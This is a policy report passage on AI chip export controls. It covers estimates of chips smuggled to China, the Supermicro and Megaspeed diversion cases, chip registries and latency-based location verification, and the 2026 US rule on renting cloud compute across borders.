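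The count also depends on how long chips stay in service. An analyst who adds up sales has to subtract the chips that have since failed or been scrapped. An A100 bought in 2021 would still add the equivalent of a third of an H100 to the total in 2026 if such chips lasted eight years, but nothing if they lasted four. Owners do not normally tell a regulator when they scrap a chip, so the analyst has to assume a lifetime.

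Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, gives some resale prices for chips sold to buyers in China. In one deal, about 2,000 chips with a manufacturer's price of $50 million sold for $103 million. In another, 4,800 chips priced at $180 million sold for $230 million. Buyers in both deals paid roughly $50,000 a chip. That price includes a premium for scarcity and legal risk, so it is a poor guide to what a used H100 costs where the trade is lawful.

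Overseers can lose track of a large fleet of chips even if no one sells it. In April 2026, the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. That is enough power for about 61,000 H100-equivalents, based on the ratio of power to chips in OpenAI's figures for 2025. Megaspeed would have had to move any servers it kept there.

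### How many chips smugglers took to China

American export controls still apply after a chip's first sale, so later owners also need a licence to send a controlled chip to China. Diversion means sending the chip there without a licence, usually through a company in a third country that has declared itself the user. Selling the chip inside China breaks no Chinese law, and dealers advertise openly. CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS considers that figure unreliable.

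Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute. The estimate, published in April 2026, leaves out chips abroad that Chinese companies rent. US rules generally allowed such rentals at the time.

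A stock of 660,000 could support about twenty simultaneous 90-day runs at the American threshold if its owners pooled it, but there is little sign that they have. Most individual orders that journalists have documented are for a few hundred to a few thousand chips, and a 90-day run at the European threshold takes about 3,250 H100s. Much of the smuggled stock may therefore be in clusters that are too small for the largest training runs but still useful for research and for running finished models.

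Every smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain and then reach a user in China. Epoch AI modeled each step separately to see whether the totals would be similar. Both models are Monte Carlo simulations, which draw a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and record the spread of the results.

The diversion model starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. One case, involving servers from Supermicro, a Californian manufacturer, accounts for 141,000 of the H100-equivalents, and Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. Epoch AI reduces the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and allows that none of Megaspeed's may have.

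The model then divides the remainder by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that journalists and investigators have found. The median rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80% in the main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The width of the final estimate depends largely on this assumption. The model's median of 530,000 H100-equivalents implies roughly 130,000 of detected smuggling after the reductions. With the same 130,000, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10%, about 220,000 at 60% and about 160,000 at 80%. The model's full range is 180,000 to 1.6 million.

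Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on research into tax evasion, where the rate is 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is 33%. It expects chip smuggling to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover earlier shipments. The argument is reasonable but relies on analogy, and Epoch AI accepts that the evidence does not show which end of the range is more accurate.

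The resale model multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper investigations in 2024 found between 70 and 100 dealers, and Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 for that year. It assumes that each dealer sold 204 to 12,000 chips a year. If 75 dealers each sold 1,600 chips, the total would be 120,000 a year, but the low ends of the two ranges give fewer than 8,000 and the high ends give 1.8 million. The model then adds chips that users import without a dealer, assuming that dealers handle about 82% of the trade. Its median estimate for the two years is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

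The final estimate averages the two models, with more weight on the diversion model. Averaging two skewed distributions raises the median and narrows the range, so some of the final figure's apparent precision comes from the averaging. Several deals also appear in both models, so their agreement is reassuring, but less so than agreement between independent measurements.

Two earlier estimates cover parts of the same period. CNAS made one for 2024, and Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, extended it through 2025. The table shows Epoch AI's comparison of the medians and 90% ranges.

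| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| ChinaTalk | Both years | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
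| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The chip counts are fairly close. The totals in H100-equivalents differ more because Epoch AI assumes smugglers carried newer chips. For 2025, it assumes about half of the smuggled chips were B200s or B300s, from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. The three estimates are also not independent, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI took much of its resale model from CNAS.

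According to Epoch AI, chip smuggling tripled between 2024 and 2025. One cause was the US decision in April 2025 to require licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for sale to China under the earlier rules. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion of controlled chips entered China over the next three months. The US has since loosened the controls on paper, and prosecutors have broken up several large smuggling networks, so the 2025 rate may not have continued.

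### What records revealed in the largest cases

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected to Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion of servers. They say the servers went to a company in Southeast Asia, which passed most of them on to China through brokers. The sales records named a customer in a permitted country, but according to the indictment, that customer had far too little capacity to store or use what it was buying. Comparing its orders with its data-centre space would have exposed the mismatch.

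The case also shows how long a known problem can stay out of public view. Epoch AI notes that the indictment came long after BIS stopped Supermicro's shipments to the company. The quantity that reached China is still uncertain. Prosecutors gave a specific value, $510 million, only for servers that arrived in April and May 2025.

In December 2025, a Commerce Department officer went to inspect servers that were supposedly in storage, but the visit did not settle where they were. Prosecutors say the servers were already in China and that Ting-Wei Sun, a Supermicro contractor, lied to the officer, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

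Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026 and faces sentencing in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial has reportedly moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Supermicro is not a defendant and has described the alleged conduct as a breach of its policies (Supermicro, 2026, *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*).

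The evidence in the Megaspeed case is a gap between two counts. Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so could have gone to China, or they could have been in storage, in transit or at a site Nvidia did not visit. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in autumn 2026 that the company had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's GPUs. Neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed has published a list that would reconcile his statement with the import figures.

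The Wall Street Journal reported that some Megaspeed servers reached a technology company in Shanghai, in violation of US controls, according to ETV Bharat's *Chinese National Charged In Singapore Played Key Role In Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to inventory all its GPUs, but it has not disclosed how many it owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

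Three governments have investigated, and each holds only part of the record. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) reports that the servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia without entering the Singapore market. To check whether the companies' declarations were true, police needed records from the countries where the servers' journey began and ended. They asked the United States for help in getting information from Supermicro but received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they could not prove any false-declaration offence by Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. Their investigation of the company and six other people continues.

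Malaysia's trade ministry is investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary re-exported any of its imports. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. The American inquiry began in 2024, and the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed has not been publicly charged so far.

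On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which means they need a licence for anything under US export control and will probably not get one. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the department cited a significant risk of diversion but did not state that any had occurred. McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, argued that the listing would barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, because the department had left out a designation that extends it to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already covers advanced accelerators wherever they are made. Either way, the listing affects future purchases and does not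 help locate the chips Megaspeed already has.

Smaller cases came to light through other kinds of records. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors called it the first conviction for diverting AI chips. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hao Global had almost no assets but had received more than $50 million in transfers linked to China.

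Staff from Nvidia and Supermicro visited a data centre in Taiwan in September 2025 to check on a company that was buying 130 servers with B300 chips, and the sale went ahead. Prosecutors say the space was too small for the servers and that a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch hid this from the inspectors. The last 56 servers attracted attention when the exporters had to apply for a strategic-goods permit, according to UDN's *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*. Prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026, and at least one of them denies the charges.

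In most of these cases, the useful evidence was a mismatch between two records: orders and floor space, imports and inventory, or a company's assets and its bank transfers. Different parties held the records, often in different countries, and compared them late. BIS also has limited resources for such comparisons. CNAS calculated that the likely profits from three reported smuggling deals, about $140 million, were more than twice the bureau's annual budget for enforcing export controls.

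### A registry of chips

A chip registry is a single record of who holds each accelerator. It would turn CNAS's proposed notices into a continuous history:

1. The manufacturer enters the chip's unique identity, its model and its first owner.
2. When the chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer both report the transfer, and the entry changes only if their reports agree.
3. When the owner moves the chip to another site or country, the owner updates its location.
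4. When the chip fails or reaches the end of its life, the owner reports the scrapping with some proof of destruction, and the registry closes the entry.
5. Inspectors compare a sample of the entries with the actual machines.

Inspectors could check a random sample instead of counting every chip. If 5% of a fleet is missing, a sample of 59 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one that the owner cannot produce (1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95). If 50,000 out of 136,000 were missing, as the two Megaspeed counts suggest, a sample of seven would be enough. The inspector has to choose the sample, because an owner who chose it could pass with most of the fleet missing. The inspector also has to confirm the identity of each chip itself.

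A registry could miss chips or record them wrongly. An owner could falsely report a working chip as destroyed, which would remove it from the count. A manufacturer may replace a faulty chip under warranty, and the registry then needs to close one entry and open another. Current owners would have to declare chips already in use, and those with something to hide have little reason to do so. Even an incomplete registry would help investigators, because they could start with a chip's last registered owner, whereas now they often start with a shipment and a company that may no longer exist.

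The register would also be commercially sensitive because it would reveal how much computing capacity each company has, and its addresses would be useful to thieves and foreign intelligence services. Regulators could reduce the risk by publishing only totals and restricting access to individual entries. This would not satisfy owners who distrust the government that runs the register, which is a serious problem for any scheme that covers several countries.

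### Proving where a chip is

Location verification checks a chip's recorded location without a site visit. The most widely discussed method measures how long a message takes to reach the chip and return. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that this method needs a few trusted computers, called landmark servers, at known locations and a chip that can prove its identity with a cryptographic key.

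A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and returns it. The landmark checks the signature, which proves that this particular chip replied, and the random number, which proves that nobody prepared the reply in advance. It also measures the time between sending and receiving. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

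d = 200 × t / 2

Here d is in kilometres and t, the round-trip time, is in milliseconds. Over fibre, a reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Signals travel faster through air, at up to 300 km per millisecond, so a limit that holds for any connection has to be 1,500 km.

The time a chip takes to reply to a landmark gives the maximum distance between them. Real cables take detours, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to sign, so a chip 100 km away may take as long to reply as one 800 km away would over an ideal connection. A fast reply therefore proves that the chip is near, but a slow one could come from any distance up to the maximum. Each maximum distance draws a circle around a landmark, and the chip must lie inside every circle, so replies to several landmarks narrow the area.

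For many export-control purposes, a rough location is enough. Hainan, the Chinese province nearest to Singapore, is almost 2,000 km away from it, so a chip said to be in Malaysia cannot be in China if it responds to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds. Checking chips in Taiwan is much harder because parts of the Chinese coast are less than 200 km away across the strait. A chip said to be in Taipei would have to respond to a nearby landmark within a millisecond or two to show that it is not on that coast.

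Smuggled chips will not usually report their location, so the method depends on there being a consequence when a chip stops replying. The chip may be broken, switched off or on an isolated network. CNAS suggested that BIS make regular proof of location a condition of the export licence, so that the owner would have to explain why a chip had stopped replying. If there were also a registry, BIS could identify the chip and who had last taken responsibility for it.

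The security of a chip's key matters more than the timing of its reply, because someone who copied the key could answer from Malaysia on behalf of a chip elsewhere. Ansari argues that hardware for AI governance should show when it has been tampered with, as the seals used by international nuclear inspectors do, since no device can withstand every attack. For location checks, that would mean inspecting the chips periodically as well as testing them remotely.

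### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a version in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification, make chipmakers share credible information about diversion, and order a study of further safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

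By November the Senate had put the bill into its version of the annual defence authorisation act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last committee chairman whose consent the bill needed agreed to include it in the final text. For the bill to become law, Congress still has to pass the defence package, as it has every year for half a century, and the president has to sign it.

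According to Eastland, the bill now calls for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". Location tracking that uses signed, timed replies gives evidence that does not rely on the owner's honesty, whereas an inventory system may only collect what the owner enters. The reliability of the evidence will therefore depend largely on which of these the Commerce Department accepts when it writes the rules.

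In May 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House. Such a law could raise the detection rate, since employees and brokers often know about diversions that don't appear in any outside record.

Nvidia has already built a version of location verification into Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool for managing data centres that it introduced in late 2025. The software runs on the customer's servers and collects data on the identity, condition and location of the GPUs. It estimates location from the delay in communicating with servers that Nvidia runs. World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* explains that the software is neither a GPS device inside the chip nor a remote off switch.

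About eleven months later, Nvidia began to make the software compulsory for some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia would have to use it to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States to use it. BIS will be able to check the identity and location of chips with the software during audits, and Nvidia will carry out physical inspections after delivery. Nvidia has not announced any penalty for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

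Fleet Intelligence covers just over 100,000 GPUs so far, equal to between 2% and 2.5% of the four to five million AI chips that Nvidia made in 2025 alone. The new requirement will increase the number, but it does not apply to customers who run their own data centres, American cloud companies or other manufacturers' chips.

Chips already sold are the largest gap in tracking. Nvidia planned to support its Blackwell chips first because they have the best functions for proving their identity. In December 2025 it was still exploring support for the two previous generations, Hopper (which includes the H100) and Ampere (which includes the A100), according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Engineers have demonstrated location checks on H100s, so at least some older chips could be tracked. But an owner has to install the software, and someone who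 bought a smuggled chip will not. Epoch AI estimates that about five-sixths of the chips smuggled to China in 2024 were Hoppers. A tracking requirement cannot locate those chips, and they will remain untracked until they wear out.

Chipmakers' main objection to tracking used to be that it was untested and perhaps impossible, as Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had argued. Nvidia has since badly weakened that argument, at least for its newer chips, by deciding to require foreign customers to accept tracking. But no one has yet shown how often the system would raise false alarms or miss real diversions across millions of chips in ordinary networks.

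Security objections have come mainly from Beijing. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in 2025 over possible backdoors (hidden means of access) in its H20 chip. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech*, Nvidia's chief security officer denied there were any and wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". A location check does not need a backdoor. It can work with a signature and a clock, without reading the customer's data or being able to stop the chip, and the owner can know exactly what it sends. The worry is more reasonable where the same software also reports on the condition and performance of a whole fleet, since that reveals how heavily a company uses its chips. Regulators could avoid this by requiring the location proof separately from the other reports.

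The trade objection is harder to answer. The bill could impose new compliance costs on Nvidia, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, and foreign customers may not want hardware that reports to an American company. For now they have few alternatives, because Huawei cannot meet demand even in China. If more alternatives become available, strict tracking could lead some buyers to choose chips that Western regulators cannot count.

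Foreign governments also have to decide what to do when a check fails on their territory. Singapore does not enforce American export controls. Its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 24 November 2026 that it was working with Washington on a mechanism that would let the United States enforce them itself, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. Wong added that Singapore did not have full information about where the chips ended up. Location data would fill part of that gap but would not identify the user, so a chip in Malaysia can pass every check while a customer in China rents it over the internet.

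## Computing power rented across borders

A company can train a model on accelerators it has never owned or imported. For example, a developer in Shanghai could sign a contract with a cloud company in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and download the finished model.

The United States largely did not regulate the rental of computing power across borders until November 2026, and several of China's leading developers came to depend on it. A new American rule requires a licence for larger rentals and makes chip suppliers ask data centres who their customers are.

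### What a cloud provider knows about its customers

Several companies often stand between a chip and its user. The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain in November 2025. Aivres, the American arm of the Chinese server maker Inspur, sold 32 racks with about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. Indosat put them in a data centre in Jakarta for INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, to use. Any record of the sale would correctly have named an Indonesian buyer, even though the chips were meant for a Chinese user.

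The provider at the end of such a chain knows who signed the contract and which bank account pays. It can also calculate the maximum training compute a customer could have used from the chip-hours it bills, without reading the customer's files. For example, 4,000 H100s rented for 60 days could perform at most about 2×10^25 FLOP, and would perform about 8×10^24 at 40% utilisation.

The total computing power a customer uses does not show whether it did one long training run or forty short experiments. Power and network measurements help, because thousands of chips work and pause in step during training, whereas the load from answering users' requests rises and falls with the time of day. These patterns suggest the kind of work, but not whether the model writes advertisements or designs proteins. Providers see less when a customer rents whole servers, because the customer installs its own software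 and can encrypt its files, and providers usually promise not to look. They see more when they run the training software for the customer.

Even the customer's identity can be unclear. A provider may know that its customer is a company in Singapore but not that the parent company is in Beijing, or that the customer resells its chip-hours to someone else. A know-your-customer check is meant to settle this by requiring the provider to establish who the customer is and who owns or controls it, as a bank does when it opens an account. Cloud computing makes this harder because the customer can also pass on the finished model.

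### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

The trade grew as American controls on chip sales tightened. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American AI chips, according to National Law Review. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by others. The shift sped up after the United States restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025. DeepSeek, however, had stockpiled enough Nvidia chips to keep training in China.

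The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that Chinese companies have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026, or 22% of their total supply of 4.6 million. It expects this to rise to 2.8 million out of 8.8 million, or 32%, by the end of 2027. ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports these figures from the South China Morning Post. Smuggled chips provide another fifth of the supply, according to the institute's figures in Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. On these estimates, more than two-fifths of the compute available to Chinese companies is either rented abroad or smuggled.

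ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also estimates that rented compute makes up about a fifth of China's total in November 2026. The share rises to a third of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in larger clusters than domestic ones. That third is equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, enough for 37 simultaneous 90-day runs at the American threshold.

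The two estimates agree more closely on the share than on the amount. If 1.2 million is a fifth of China's compute, the total is about six million, well above the institute's 4.6 million. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third. It lowered that estimate after rebuilding its model, even though the rented capacity that analysts could track was growing. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how many contracts there are, so all these figures depend on assumptions about who is using which building.

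The buildings are fairly easy to find. ChinaTalk calculated from Epoch AI's data that sites with probable Chinese tenants in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, and on the Indonesian island of Batam added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. Three sites in Johor account for roughly 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI links to Chinese tenants. Identifying the tenants is partly guesswork. DayOne, which runs the two largest sites, gets 69% of its revenue from a technology company with a short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

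Oracle had reportedly agreed to rent Tencent 100,000 chips for five years, but cancelled in early November 2026 after American officials raised concerns. ByteDance and Alibaba had tried to buy chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Their licence applications covered 1.12 million Nvidia H200s, about as much compute as all of China's rentals, and BIS returned them without a decision. The applications gave BIS an exact quantity and a destination, while the rentals required no such filing.

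Even less is known about Chinese companies that rent chips inside the United States. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) says the amount is unknown but calculates that a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to the compute China owns. By King's estimate, China owns less than 5% as much compute as the United States, so a 60% increase would take about 3% of the American total.

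### Earlier attempts at regulation

American export controls apply to goods, software and technology. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The cloud industry relied widely on this advice, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes. An October 2023 rule required a licence to send advanced chips to any country if they were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not say whether this covered chips rented to such an entity.

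In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed know-your-customer rules for American cloud providers. Providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and report when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. A year later, President Trump removed part of the legal basis by revoking Executive Order 14110. No final rule followed, and in April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* was still calling for such a scheme.

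The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have restricted overseas leasing to Chinese customers, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS issued a weaker policy statement instead. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, supplying chips to a cloud provider that trained models for Chinese companies became a "red flag", a warning sign that the chips might serve weapons programmes or military intelligence, but did not in itself require a licence.

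A narrower reporting duty came in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for selling chips such as the H200 to China. Applicants must list any intended remote users in China and seven other places, including companies whose ultimate parent is in one of them, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. This requirement applies only to chips sold under those licences.

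Congress has considered a more general solution, the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the 2018 export-control law to foreigners who use controlled hardware over a network. BIS could then regulate access even when nothing crossed a border. The House passed versions of the bill in 2024 and January 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) still listed it as future legislation in early December 2026. BIS had supported the bill, which WilmerHale reads as a sign that the bureau thought it lacked the power to act alone.

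### The licence trigger

BIS acted without the new law. It released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in mid-November, and the rule took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release (2026).

Under the main provision, anyone who supplies advanced chips or servers to a data centre outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Restricted companies are those with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips concerned.

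The limit of 12 million TPP equals about 760 H100s, at 15,800 TPP each. Five of Nvidia's 72-chip B200 racks, at 2.6 million TPP each, exceed it, and the 32 racks in Jakarta would total about seven times the limit.

TPP also converts into training compute. At 16 bits, 12 million TPP is a peak speed of 12,000,000 ÷ 16 = 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5×10^17. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so at 40% utilisation:

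7.5×10^17 × 0.4 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP

A customer at the limit could therefore almost reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations in a year of training. It could complete a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in about four months, but a run of 10^26 would take more than ten years. If the customer used 8-bit numbers, the same chips would run about twice as fast, and because the European Commission counts every operation equally, the customer could pass the threshold within the year.

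The trigger measures capacity rather than use. A customer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below it, while one that rents 7,000 for a month goes far above it, although the first gets more chip-hours. Capacity is easier to check in advance, when the supplier has to decide whether it needs a licence, but a licensing system based on capacity does not record how much training anyone did.

The limit applies to a single data centre or to a group of "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data over a network. An operator that gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s at each of three linked sites has to count all 1,200. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) notes that the rule does not settle whether an operator must also combine the H100s it rents to unrelated Chinese customers, such as two that rent 500 each.

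The licence requirement can also arise years after a lawful sale. If a data centre starts renting more than the permitted amount to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer, even though the chips have not moved. Operators that already had such customers must obtain a licence, not just apply for one, by 17 February 2027. BIS will decide case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, expects about a hundred more applications a year.

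### Owners, intermediaries and missing answers

The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, so the operator has to look beyond the company that signs the contract. Holland & Knight explains that "for" includes cases where a customer from an unrestricted country trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or merely supplies models to it. A Singapore start-up that sells a Chinese retailer access to its chatbot could count as supplying models, but the operator would have to know who the start-up's customers are to find out.

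Suppliers must obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers, including whether it looks for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or apply for a licence before delivering. Under an ordinary knowledge test, a supplier is safer if it asks few questions. The presumption removes much of that advantage, so it may improve visibility more than the limit of 12 million does.

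However, the information goes first to the supplier, which has to keep records of the data centre's checks. The rule does not require regular reports to BIS on who rents how many chips. BIS sees the details when someone applies for a licence or when it asks for the records. It would still have to combine information from many suppliers to learn how much one developer rents in total.

BIS also says that some large rentals were already illegal. It argues that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" always covered chips whose only or main remote user was a restricted company, with "main" meaning more than half of the computing power. Holland & Knight reports that BIS advises companies to disclose breaches voluntarily. Such disclosures could reveal much about past rentals, but Morrison Foerster calls the legal claims contestable, and a company that relied on BIS's earlier advice has reason to dispute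 them before disclosing anything.

### The exemption for recommender systems

No licence is needed for computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank, filter or suggest products and content to users. BIS argues that these functions do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption requires a filing with BIS.

The same accelerators can switch from running a video feed to training a language model within a day. Confirming that a customer only runs a video feed requires knowing what its software does, which the provider usually cannot see. Power and network records could reveal a large training run, but they might not show whether it was for a language model, because recommender systems also need training. If ByteDance is the main customer at DayOne's two Johor sites, a broad reading of the exemption could leave much of the largest known block of rented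 compute outside the licensing system. McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, told ChinaTalk that such a reading would create a very large loophole.

### Named countries and monthly reports

A separate provision requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS chose the five because of the risk of diversion, and the Commerce Department can add others. BIS again reviews applications case by case, and National Law Review (2026) says it will consider how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the bureau. Holland & Knight says the United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for a few preapproved companies.

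Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States do not need a licence in the five countries if the exporter files monthly reports on each transaction. These reports make it possible to keep a running total of TPP, and are due on the first business day of the following month. For Oracle's site in Batam, they would show how many new chips arrived and name any additional end users known at the time, but would not show how many hours each customer later used.

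Data centres in the United States are the largest omission. The Carnegie Endowment points out that selling chips to a company that operates there is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has few means of restricting who uses the chips remotely. A Chinese developer can still rent computing power in Virginia that would now need a licence in Johor. ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify the point. The abandoned 2024 proposal would have covered these US providers.

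### Whether to restrict rental at all

Supporters of the rule argue that if the controls are meant to limit what Chinese developers can train, they should cover renting chips as well as buying them. American law already required a licence to sell an advanced chip to a Chinese company anywhere in the world, and a rented chip can do the same computations as a purchased one. BIS says models trained on rented chips could help with weapons design and cyber-espionage.

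In May 2026, before the rule, the Carnegie Endowment suggested that Washington might have had good reasons to let Chinese technology companies rent cloud computing. Renting let the government see what those companies were doing, kept customers for American products, and preserved leverage, since a provider can end a rental but cannot take back a chip it has sold. Oracle's cancelled lease supports the point about leverage.

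In practice, the rentals gave the government less insight, because cloud companies could see their customers' activity but the government had no regular access to that information. During 2026, independent estimates of Chinese rentals still ranged from a fifth to a third of the country's compute. ChinaTalk argued in April that Washington should require customer checks even if it did not want to obstruct the rentals. Keeping the trade open for the sake of insight therefore makes little sense unless the rentals are also reported.

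The argument is stronger if licences are rarely granted, because Chinese developers would then move what work they could to domestic chips. Huawei's limited output would slow the move, but in time the United States could have less influence over Chinese developers and know less about them.

The commercial loss looks modest for the American industry as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, had forecast that China's largest cloud companies would lease nearly 4 gigawatts overseas by 2029, while ChinaTalk expects the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by the end of 2026. The loss would be much heavier in Johor, where DayOne, for example, gets most of its revenue from one customer.

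### First effects

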